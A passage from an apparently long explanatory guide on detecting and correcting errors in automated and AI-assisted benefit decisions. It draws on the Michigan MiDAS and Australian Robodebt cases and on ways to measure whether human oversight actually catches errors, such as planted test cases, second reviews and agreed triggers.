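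In the benefits office, the analyst finds that a change to the application form in March broke the import of pay details from one payroll company's payslips. The office decided 800 applications with faulty data before anyone noticed. The analyst should search for applications that used this import rather than for incomes of zero, because the fault may have dropped one of an applicant's two payslips and left a plausible figure.

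The analyst then rescores all 800 applications with the correct income, using the model version that originally scored them, because a newer version would mix the effect of the fault with that of the update. The corrected scores move 120 applications across the threshold of 17.

| Result of rescoring | Cases | What the office does |
|---|---|---|
| Same side of the threshold | 680 | Reads every refusal and reduction; finds out whether the faulty income also reached the summary or the award calculation |
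| Flagged, but should not have been | 70 | Confirms the outcome; finds 30 people who received their money late because of the check |
| Not flagged, but should have been | 50 | Carries out the check that these applications missed |

Reading the 120 files takes 30 hours, while reading all 800 would take 200. If the 50 unchecked applications resemble other flagged ones, about 12 contain a serious error. The office should pay any shortfall in full, with arrears. If it overpaid someone who gave the right information, the mistake was its own, so it could correct future payments and, if the law allows, write off the overpayment.

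The 30 people who were paid late should get compensation as well as an apology. Three weeks' interest on £600 at 8% a year comes to £2.76, which won't cover a £25 charge for late rent. The office could pay each person a fixed £50 without asking for a claim form, at a total cost of £1,500, and let anyone with larger losses ask for more.

If the office had waited for appeals and each of the 30 people had a one in ten chance of appealing, it would have heard from about three of them, and there is about one chance in 24 that it would have heard from nobody. Different appeals officers might have handled the appeals months apart, and each would have seen only an isolated delay. The 50 people whose applications missed a check would probably not appeal, because those who were overpaid have no reason to and those who were underpaid may not know it.

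### The records a correction depends on

None of this is possible unless the office saved the right things when it made each decision.

| Record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The output exactly as the official saw it, including the text of summaries and drafts | Establishing what could have misled the official |
| The facts the tool used, and their source | Finding other cases with the same bad data |
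| The system version, settings and any prompt | Rescoring fairly |
| The threshold and ground rule in force | Judging the official by the right rule |
| The official's finding, reason and documents opened | Separating a mistake by the official from a mistake in the rule |
| Who or what completed each step, and when | Showing whether a person decided |
| Each notice, where it went and whether it arrived | Reopening cases in which the person never had a chance to reply |
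| The correction, its cause and any payment | Recognising the same fault next time |

The New Zealand Ministry for Regulation tells regulators to document AI's role in any decision clearly enough to explain it, because people there have a legal right to ask how an agency reached a decision about them.

The office should keep these records for as long as it can reopen a decision or pursue a debt. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, sought to recover supposed overpayments from as early as 2010–11, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the public inquiry's report. The EU's AI Act will require logs to be kept for at least six months, which would have been far too short for those cases.

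### Michigan: a missing reply became fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using its MiDAS system in October 2013. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*, MiDAS followed fixed "logic trees" and was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". When a claimant's record didn't match an employer's, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. People had 10 days to answer online or 14 by post, and the system treated a missing answer as intentional fraud. It could also find fraud based on certain multiple-choice answers, even if the claimant denied meaning to mislead anyone. The penalty was two to four times the supposed overpayment. One claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, got a bill for $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. If people didn't pay, the agency took their tax refunds and then part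 of their wages.

No one checked for evidence of intent before the agency labelled a mismatch as fraud. Having staff decide cases didn't add that check, because they applied the same logic trees.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automated fraud findings in August 2015 and spent 2016 reviewing those that the computer had made alone. It did not commit to a full review of cases that involved staff until January 2017, after Congressman Sander Levin had raised concerns (*UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer*, 2017). The agency's final figures, published in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), cover only findings that nobody had appealed.

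| Original finding made by | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

If the agency had reviewed only cases handled without human involvement, about 9,900 unsound findings would have remained in place. The agency attributes about 40,000 wrongful accusations to errors in the system, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). The number of reversals is higher because some people had several cases.

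A reversal didn't always mean that the person owed nothing. The agency says most of those cleared had been overpaid but hadn't intended fraud. That is hard to reconcile with its earlier breakdown of 6,872 reversals in cases with staff involvement, in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72% of them, the agency had spread a quarter's wages evenly over the weeks, which could make someone appear to have worked while claiming. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this method, and the agency reversed such cases unless an employer supplied weekly figures. Without those figures, nobody could know whether the claimant had been overpaid. In another 15%, the agency reached the claimant and got new information, and in 5% there had been no overpayment.

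Data faults contributed too. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes agency records that point to a major data-import problem, which often led MiDAS to accuse people without all the information it needed. Fixing the data alone would not have removed the averaging rule or the rule about missing replies.

### Warnings, delay and repayment in Michigan

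According to the District Court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had unsuccessfully recommended against the fraud logic trees. Staff eventually told the director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, that the system was finding fraud too often, and she had automated fraud findings switched off. In September 2015 the US Department of Labor wrote that an automated system may not make such findings. Moffet-Massey replied a week later that staff had found no such limit in the regulations. The department formally found a violation in November, and the agency repeated its position in a letter that Geskey drafted.

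Some of the staff closest to claimants couldn't intervene in their cases. The head of the overpayment collection unit had no power to stop collection. When callers asked about the fraud decision, the unit's staff told them to hang up and call customer service.

It took 22 months to stop the automated findings and another two years to finish the review. The agency refunded about $20.8 million, but in February 2019 some 500 people still hadn't claimed their share, according to the Michigan Governor's Office's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019). The state's highest court ruled in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that claimants could sue for damages, and a judge gave final approval to a $20 million settlement in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).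 Only those who had lost money without a chance to defend themselves qualified, just over 3,000 people according to WXYZ's *3,000+ Michiganders will finally be reimbursed after wrongfully accused of unemployment fraud*.

### Why few appeals prove little

Appeals resolved 4,955 of Michigan's fraud cases from this period, while 62,784 went unappealed, so only about 7% of the findings were tested on appeal. The agency later reversed 70% of the unappealed findings, which a manager might have assumed people accepted because they hadn't appealed.

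People appeal only if they know about a decision, understand it, act in time and think the effort worthwhile. Many in Michigan learned of the accusation after the 30-day deadline passed, and the notices didn't mention that the agency could accept a late appeal for a good reason. Even those who appealed had to wait. The backlog of all unemployment appeals passed 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

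The results of the appeals were a better warning than their number. A state audit found that the fraud finding was upheld in only 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). This does not establish the 92% error rate that Open Minds gives for the whole system, since people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. But the 8% figure was reason enough to check a random sample of the findings that nobody had appealed. With 70% of those findings unsound, a sample of 20 would have contained about 14 unsound ones.

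### What an appeal needs

An appeal can test the AI's part in a decision only if the affected person receives notice and a usable explanation, and the reviewer is free to disagree with the AI's output and able to change the result.

Notice has to reach the person. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Ruling awaited on class-action suit against UI Agency*, Michigan posted messages to online accounts that people had stopped using once their benefits ended, and a state audit criticised it for repeatedly writing to addresses that had returned its letters. The agency wasn't always solely at fault, since Cahoo admitted to deleting its emails, but those emails told her only to check her account and gave no hint that she was accused of fraud. The benefits office should treat a returned letter or unopened message as a sign that it hasn't given notice, and try the phone or another address before it takes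 anything away.

The explanation should state the facts behind the decision, because those are what an applicant can dispute. A list of model weights would help almost nobody. Michigan's notices told people that they had misled the agency without explaining why it thought they had done so on purpose. A refusal from the benefits office might read:

> We have refused your application because you told us you had no income in April, but the payslip you sent on 3 May shows £1,400. With that income you do not qualify. A computer score led us to check your application. The score was not a reason for the refusal, and an official made the decision. If the payslip or the amount is wrong, you can appeal by phone, in writing or in person by 30 June. We can accept a later appeal if you have a good reason. Someone who has not worked on your case will review your appeal and can change the decision.

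That reviewer should start with the original documents, as the office's rule for summaries requires, and must be free to depart from the ground rule on scores, because that rule may have caused the error. In Michigan, for example, an appeals officer who had to reapply the logic trees would have reached the same finding of fraud.

People with the power to change a decision also need the power to pause collection. Grant Bauserman, the lead claimant in the Michigan case, received a demand for $19,910 in December 2014 and protested on time. The agency took his tax refund the following June and did not declare its findings void until September, after which it returned the money. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* (2024) describes a separate $55 million settlement, which a court preliminarily approved that year, over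 repayments the agency had demanded before dealing with people's protests or appeals. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), Australia's public inquiry, recommended that staff not start or continue recovery while a person disputes the debt, unless the law expressly allows it.

### Robodebt: claimants won and the scheme carried on

Australia's Robodebt scheme failed differently, because many people did appeal and win. It took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period and compared the result with what they had reported each fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and truthfully reported no income for 13 fortnights on benefits. Averaging over the whole year gives them A$1,000 in every fortnight, so they appear to have hidden A$13,000. If people couldn't explain the difference, the department recorded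 a debt.

Under Robodebt, nobody had to establish what a person had actually earned in each fortnight before claiming money back, and nobody with the power to stop the scheme made sure that averaging income was a lawful basis for a debt. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

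The Robodebt scheme ran until November 2019, more than four years after it began, despite clear warnings. A tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging as proof of a debt, and the government had legal advice that the method was unlawful. The public was heavily criticising the scheme by the end of 2016. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that several oversight bodies had made inquiries.

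A tribunal can correct the case in front of it, but other people benefit only if the agency acts on the tribunal's reasons. The Royal Commission therefore recommended a system for alerting senior officials to significant tribunal decisions and publishing those with wider legal or policy importance. It also wanted agencies to finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they hadn't. In the benefits office, an appeals officer could send any successful appeal whose cause might affect others to the head of benefits within five working days. The head would then order a search for similar cases or write down why none was needed.

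The government refunded or cancelled the Robodebt debts, and in 2022 paid about A$112 million under a first settlement. The claimants' lawyers reopened the case after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, and in June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million. The new settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone pursued under the scheme died. The judge noted many documented deaths connected with Robodebt demands.

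People had to register for compensation. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) set a deadline of 6 March 2026, after which they would lose their claim, although the court later accepted registrations up to 15 May. About 125,000 registered, according to SBS, though not all of the 433,000 were necessarily eligible. Like an appeal, a registration deadline leaves out people who miss the letter or can't face another form. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, gives March 2027 as the expected end of fixed payments and mid-2028 as the expected start of individually assessed ones. Someone who received a demand in 2016 could therefore wait 12 years. The fixed payment is the better model for a small office, provided it goes to everyone on the list without registration.

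### What carries over to AI

Both failures came largely from fixed rules that people had written, so neither shows how often a modern AI system goes wrong. But the worst decisions didn't depend on the technology. An office using AI scores could also presume fraud by default, send uninformative notices and collect disputed debts.

Correction is harder with AI in some ways. An analyst can rerun the averaging formula years later and get the same answer for every case, but a model's supplier may have withdrawn the old version. Yorke also found that a language model can give different answers to the same question even when the setup is unchanged. An office that didn't save the summary an official read in March may never be able to recreate it.

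Outsiders would also find the fault harder to spot than the one in income averaging, which anyone with irregular earnings could have explained. The Royal Commission recommended publishing the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them. Few people could find a mistake in a model's code, so an office that uses AI should also publish what information the model uses, its threshold, its test results and the ground rule that staff follow.

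Faults in summaries are the hardest to trace, because there is no score to recalculate. The analyst has to work out what the bad summaries have in common. If a summary left out a hospital letter because the tool couldn't read scanned pages, the office can list every decided case with a scanned attachment and have an official read the scans, starting with the refusals.

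## Measuring whether the oversight works

A log of corrections counts only the errors that somebody noticed. Once the 15-minute checks are routine, the benefits office also needs to know how many errors its officials look at and let through, and whether that number is rising. The office can't rely on a good field trial for long, because staff can respond less to a score over time.

### Why an override rate alone says little

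The easiest figure to collect is the share of flags that officials dismiss. Dismissing a false flag follows the office's ground rule, but many dashboards would count it as an override. Of the 2,000 flags a year, 1,500 are false, so an official who got every case right would dismiss 75% of them. An official who dismissed 75% at random, without opening a file, would have the same rate.

| Official | Flags dismissed | Real errors found | Real errors dismissed | False flags upheld |
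|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1,500 (75%) | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful but fallible | 1,500 (75%) | 375 | 125 | 125 |
| Dismisses at random | 1,500 (75%) | 125 | 375 | 375 |

A very high or very low dismissal rate indicates a problem. Officials who dismissed 98% of flags would let through at least 460 real errors, and officials who dismissed only 20% would uphold at least 1,100 false flags. But a normal rate does not show that officials are dismissing the right flags.

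Bail judges show the same pattern. Angelova and colleagues found that a few judges did better than the algorithm, but these judges overrode it about as often as the others, at similar scores and for similar-looking defendants. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. For example, the weaker judges detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release.

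The researchers could compare the judges because the court assigned cases more or less at random. They measured each judge's results against what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. A benefits office could likewise assign its ordinary files to officials at random, while a team leader keeps allocating the specialised ones. Each official would then get a similar mix of ordinary files, and large differences in the errors they find would be worth investigating.

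### Override records by team and group

Override records are more useful when they include the direction of the change, the reason, the team and the applicant's group. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) found that reoffending fell when parole officers chose stricter supervision than an algorithm recommended. A rate that combined stricter and more lenient overrides would have hidden this. The result doesn't prove that the officers picked the right people, because closer supervision might have reduced reoffending among other parolees too.

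An overall rate can also hide differences between groups of applicants. Suppose two teams in the benefits office each dismiss 75% of flags, and a quarter of their flagged applicants are over 60. One team dismisses 75% in both age groups. The other dismisses 80% of flags on younger applicants but only 60% of those on older ones, which also averages 75%. This difference could be unfair, or older applicants' files could contain more real errors. The office can find out by having someone recheck a random sample of files from each group. Albright used records broken down in this way to detect the uneven effect of Kentucky's bail recommendation on Black and white defendants.

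### Planted test cases

To measure how many errors officials catch, an office needs files whose correct answers it already knows. Fogliato and colleagues had such files by accident, because of a fault in Allegheny County's scores. An office can create them deliberately by planting test cases among the real ones.

The analyst takes closed files, removes anything that identifies the applicant and inserts a known error into each. In one file, the tool has recorded an income of zero although there is a payslip. In another, the AI summary omits a hospital stay. The analyst mixes these files into the week's work and makes sure no letter or payment can result. Officials know that some files are planted but not which ones.

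Suppose they find 45 of 60 planted errors in a year, a detection rate of 75%. The usual formula for a 95% interval around a share from a small sample, called the Wilson interval, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.75, n = 60 and z = 1.96, this gives (0.782 ± 0.114) ÷ 1.064, or about 63% to 84%. The office's figures so far are based on the assumption that officials find every error in a flagged file. At a detection rate of 75% they would find 375 of the 500, so the tool and the officials together would catch about 38% of all serious errors instead of half.

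The office should plant 60 sound files as well. Otherwise, an official who reported an error in every file would get a perfect score.

The result also depends on how hard the planted errors are. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't reveal, and participants knew that those checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 defects (39%), but the rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. An office that wants to compare results from year to year must therefore keep the mix of easy and hard cases roughly constant.

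Confidence ratings could not have replaced the planted defects as a measure of oversight, because participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the misses. They had been more careful on the tasks they got right, spending 10.8 minutes on average compared with 5.8 on those they missed. Dissanayake and colleagues therefore distinguish perceived oversight (how well people think they checked), behavioural oversight (what they did) and effective oversight (whether they found and fixed the defect). The participants checked Python code and most were not expert programmers, so the 39% shouldn't be applied to benefit files. A similar gap between confidence and results probably exists there, and is at least worth testing for.

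Feedback may help a little. Participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen their first results, though they had also had more practice. A visible failure may have sharpened their attention only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a faultless task came in between. These small numbers suggest that an office should plant test cases throughout the year instead of holding one test day.

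### Second reviews and repeated audits

In the benefits office, a second person already decides any case where the finding would leave the applicant worse off, but nobody rechecks the flags that officials clear. Rechecking a random sample of 100 cleared flags each year would take 25 hours. A reviewer who missed nothing would find no real errors in the sample from a perfect official, about eight from the fallible official in the table and about 25 from the one who dismisses flags at random.

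Two officials can also review the same file separately, but the office should allow for chance when it counts how often they agree. Two officials who each cleared 75% of flags at random would agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). A common correction, Cohen's kappa, measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance they reach. If they agree on 85% of files, kappa is (0.85 − 0.625) ÷ (1 − 0.625) = 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Officials who agree perfectly can still both make the same mistake.

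Disagreements between reviewers are often more useful than the score. *Does Peer Review Work?* reports a randomised trial in which half of the food safety inspectors in Seattle and King County took part in peer review. Pairs visited the same premises, scored them separately and compared notes. They cited major violations differently in 60% of visits, even when they had seen the same conditions. According to *Stanford Lawyer*, peer review made inspectors more consistent because those who had been reluctant to cite violations began to cite more.

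Planted cases and second reviews can't find errors in files that nobody opened, so the weekly audit of unflagged applications has to continue. Each quarter, the audit covers 260 files and should find about seven serious errors.

### Checks after a model or policy changes

A new model can need a different amount of checking even if it is about as accurate as the old one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. In an office with 20,000 outputs a year and 15-minute checks, that difference would be 480 hours of checking a year.

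After an update, the benefits office should therefore retest the tool's outputs and then plant new cases of the same difficulty. If officials found 45 of 60 planted errors before the update and 36 of 60 afterwards, the drop of 15 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 17 points, so the office couldn't yet tell whether officials had become worse at finding errors. Reliably detecting a drop of that size takes about 150 planted errors before the update and 150 after it. A small office might plant a year's supply of test cases in the first two months after a major update and accept that it will detect only a large drop.

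A change in benefit law can make the answer key wrong. For example, an award that was an error in March may be correct in April. Somebody has to rework the planted files before officials see them, or the office will mark people down for applying the new law.

### What checklists and empirical tests can prove

The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems to be effective, but it doesn't explain how to test that. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two approaches. An auditor can work through a checklist based on Article 14, or researchers can observe whether overseers detect bad outputs and override them correctly. The costs below are rough estimates for the benefits office.

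| | Checklist audit | Empirical test |
|---|---|---|
| Method | An auditor confirms that training, instructions and a stop button exist | Officials review 60 files with planted errors and 60 sound ones |
| Cost | Two or three days a year | 30 hours of officials' time and perhaps 120 hours of preparation |
| Can prove | That a required condition is missing | Roughly how often these officials catch these kinds of error |
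| Cannot prove | That anyone catches errors | That they would catch other kinds, or still will after a change |

A larger empirical programme costs much more. Langer and colleagues point out that it needs people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, that findings may not transfer to other settings, and that one study is often not enough. It is also unclear how often to repeat the tests, and some requirements, such as fairness, have no agreed right answer to test against. But without concrete standards, an organisation can later defend almost any arrangement as the best possible, which is a good reason to write down the pass mark before testing.

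They suggest running an empirical test when a checklist gives an unclear result. That seems too late for decisions about people's income, because a checklist can give a clear result and still be wrong about whether officials catch errors. The benefits office should use the checklist to find missing equipment and training cheaply, and run the planted cases whatever the checklist shows.

### Who watches which figures

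Gaube and colleagues propose dividing this work into three layers of oversight. In each layer, people repeat the same cycle of monitoring the system, assessing the risk, deciding what to do and intervening. The layers differ in what people monitor and what they can change.

| Layer | Who, in the benefits office | What they monitor | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Officials and team leaders | Single outputs and decisions | Correct a finding, hold back a letter |
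| Systemic | The analyst and the head of benefits | Planted cases, audits, overrides by team and group | Change the threshold, rule, training or model |
| Compliance | The risk officer, with a lawyer | Notices, logs, required tests | Demand a repair or restrict the system |

Information also has to move between layers. For example, an official who corrects an income of zero should alert the analyst to a possible fault. Monitoring can fail because the right information doesn't reach people, or because they overlook or misinterpret it. The researchers tried a template based on the framework in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. It helped them find gaps in responsibility, but they haven't tested whether it reduces harm.

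The framework doesn't specify how independent the people who measure the oversight should be. Many organisations decide this using a model called the three lines of defence. Operational managers are responsible for the risks of their service, risk staff set policy and challenge the managers, and internal audit checks both and reports to the governing body.

For *Embedding ethical AI risks in public sector risk management practice*, Sattlegger and Bharosa (2024) asked people who manage AI risks in Dutch public bodies how this works. They held 11 interviews and ran a survey that 72 people started and 54 mostly completed. Nearly half of the respondents said their organisation used the model, though several added that it existed mainly on paper. Some 63% disagreed that their organisation had clearly assigned responsibility for identifying and reducing ethical risks, and 64% disagreed that it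 independently audited how it managed them. The sample came partly from the researchers' own networks, so the percentages don't represent Dutch government as a whole. But people who work on AI risk and choose to answer such a survey probably come from the better-prepared organisations.

When nobody had assigned the work of overseeing AI, staff at a Dutch regulator wrote their own guidelines, tried them out and changed them as they went. For *Improvising Accountability*, Gagua (2025) spent about a year and a half with the agency, which was developing AI to select inspections. Gagua interviewed 15 people, including inspectors, data scientists and managers, and attended five meetings. One manager said, "We thought legal was handling the risk documentation, but they assumed we had it." Gagua describes the staff's position as "responsibility without mandate". One team built a tool to explain the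 model's outputs, then found that most users didn't understand it.

Gagua sees resilience in this and challenges the assumption that more formal procedures are the answer. The preliminary findings concern transparency, where the argument is reasonable because the people closest to a tool often know best how to explain it. The argument is much weaker for the decision to stop a system, because an official who has to improvise the authority to switch off a scoring tool will probably wait for somebody else to do it.

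### Triggers agreed in advance

The benefits office should therefore decide which results require action, and who takes it, before it sees any results.

| Trigger | Action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Officials find fewer than 38 of 60 planted errors, and one team accounts for most of the misses | Retrain that team | The team's manager, within a month |
| The misses are spread across teams, or pairs of officials take different actions on more than 10% of files | Change the ground rule or reduce the workload | The head of benefits, within ten working days |
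| The audit finds 14 or more errors in a quarter's 260 unflagged files, or sound applications from one age group are wrongly flagged more often by over three points, confirmed on a second batch | Restrict the system by choosing the affected kind of application for checks at random | The head of benefits; the risk officer can impose a restriction for ten working days |
| An untested version goes live, officials see wrong scores and nobody knows how many, or the system refuses a claim without an official | Switch the system off | The head of benefits or a deputy, the same day |

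The trigger levels have to allow for chance. If officials' true detection rate stayed at 75%, they would find fewer than 38 of 60 planted errors only about one time in 65. If it fell to 60%, the trigger would detect the fall about two times in three. The audit trigger is slower, because even if errors among unflagged applications doubled, there would be a 58% chance of finding 14 or more in any one quarter.

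Retraining staff can backfire, though it is the most tempting response because it requires no change to the system or its managers. In a review of 21 studies of public sector AI, Gagua, van der Voort and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible AI Governance in the Public Sector*, found that training sometimes increased staff's reliance on AI and weakened oversight. Training with cases where the AI is known to be wrong, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends, seems a better choice than another presentation on how the tool works.

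If the tool is switched off, the office loses the score and has to fall back on random checks, so it could miss about eight more errors each week. A rise in missed cases therefore leads only to a restriction. A refusal by the system leads to a shutdown because it could leave someone without rent money. The head of benefits should restart the tool only after the risk officer has confirmed in writing that the new version passed its tests.

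Internal audit shouldn't hold any of these powers, because it would then have to audit its own decisions. It should check whether managers acted when a trigger was met, and tell the chief executive if they didn't. In the review by Gagua and colleagues, audits supported accountability where there was enforcement and the capacity to follow up, but became symbolic in a more fragmented organisation.

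### How measurement is gamed

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals decides disputes over veterans' benefits. Under its quality programme, a team of lawyers reviewed a random 5–10% of judges' draft decisions for errors. In *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) examined nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016 and found that these reviews had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or courts sent cases back, even though the programme looked excellent on paper.

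The Board nevertheless reported accuracy of 91% to 95%. It counted errors leniently, and when a veteran appealed a decision that reviewers had approved, the court returned the case nearly three-quarters of the time, according to SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*. Veterans presumably appealed the weaker decisions, so this doesn't mean that three-quarters of all approved decisions were wrong. The reviewers also had two conflicting jobs, since every error they reported lowered the accuracy figure that the Board presented to Congress. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* describes similar confusion about the purpose of quality assurance at three federal agencies. GAO, the congressional audit office, later found that the Board still hadn't fully assessed the causes of common errors.

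According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Virginia's social services department admitted hiring a consultant who trained staff to find food-benefit decisions "correct" by any means or, failing that, to find a reason to drop the case from the sample. The state department's quality-control workers had objected that the methods lacked integrity, the Justice Department says. The state department received federal performance bonuses for 2011, 2012 and 2013 based on the results. The federal Food and Nutrition Service identified concerns about this kind of data in 2014 and suspended its annual reporting of error rates.

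Dropping or relabelling a few files is enough to change an audit's result. The benefits office's yearly audit is expected to find about 29 errors in 1,040 unflagged files, or 2.8%. If staff dropped ten of the files with errors and relabelled five more as correct, the report would show 14 errors in 1,030 files, or 1.4%. To prevent this, internal audit should draw the sample, keep the answers to the planted cases and recheck some files itself. Any dropped file should count as an error until someone outside the service accepts the reason for dropping it. The head of benefits shouldn't receive a bonus for a low error rate, because the easiest way to lower the rate is to check files less carefully.

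### When measurement becomes surveillance

Officials can game the figures too, especially if they fear them. If every missed error counts against them, they may query valid applications to be safe. If the office counts completed files, they may clear flags too fast. The office can detect the first habit by planting valid applications and the second by planting errors, but neither test removes the pressure behind the habit. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that staff with throughput targets be able to override a system without harming their careers.

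More monitoring of the person wouldn't necessarily help. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded participants' eye movements, heart measurements, keystrokes and cursor movements. Neither eye movements nor heart measurements reliably showed whether somebody had fixed a hidden defect. Participants who fixed the defect spent 62% of the task without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, compared with 43% for those who missed it. Software that treated time without typing as idleness would have penalised the participants who fixed the defect more than those who missed it.

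Individual scores from planted cases are also imprecise. If six officials each receive ten of the 60 planted errors, one who finds six has a detection rate somewhere between 31% and 83%. That is too imprecise to rank or discipline officials. They still need to see their own results, though, so that anyone who keeps missing medical evidence finds out.

The office could show each official their own results and the correct answers within a week, and give managers team figures. A team leader would see one person's results only for coaching, and only after that person had reviewed at least 30 planted errors, which would take about three years at ten a year. If the leader had concerns sooner, they could go through some recent files with the official.
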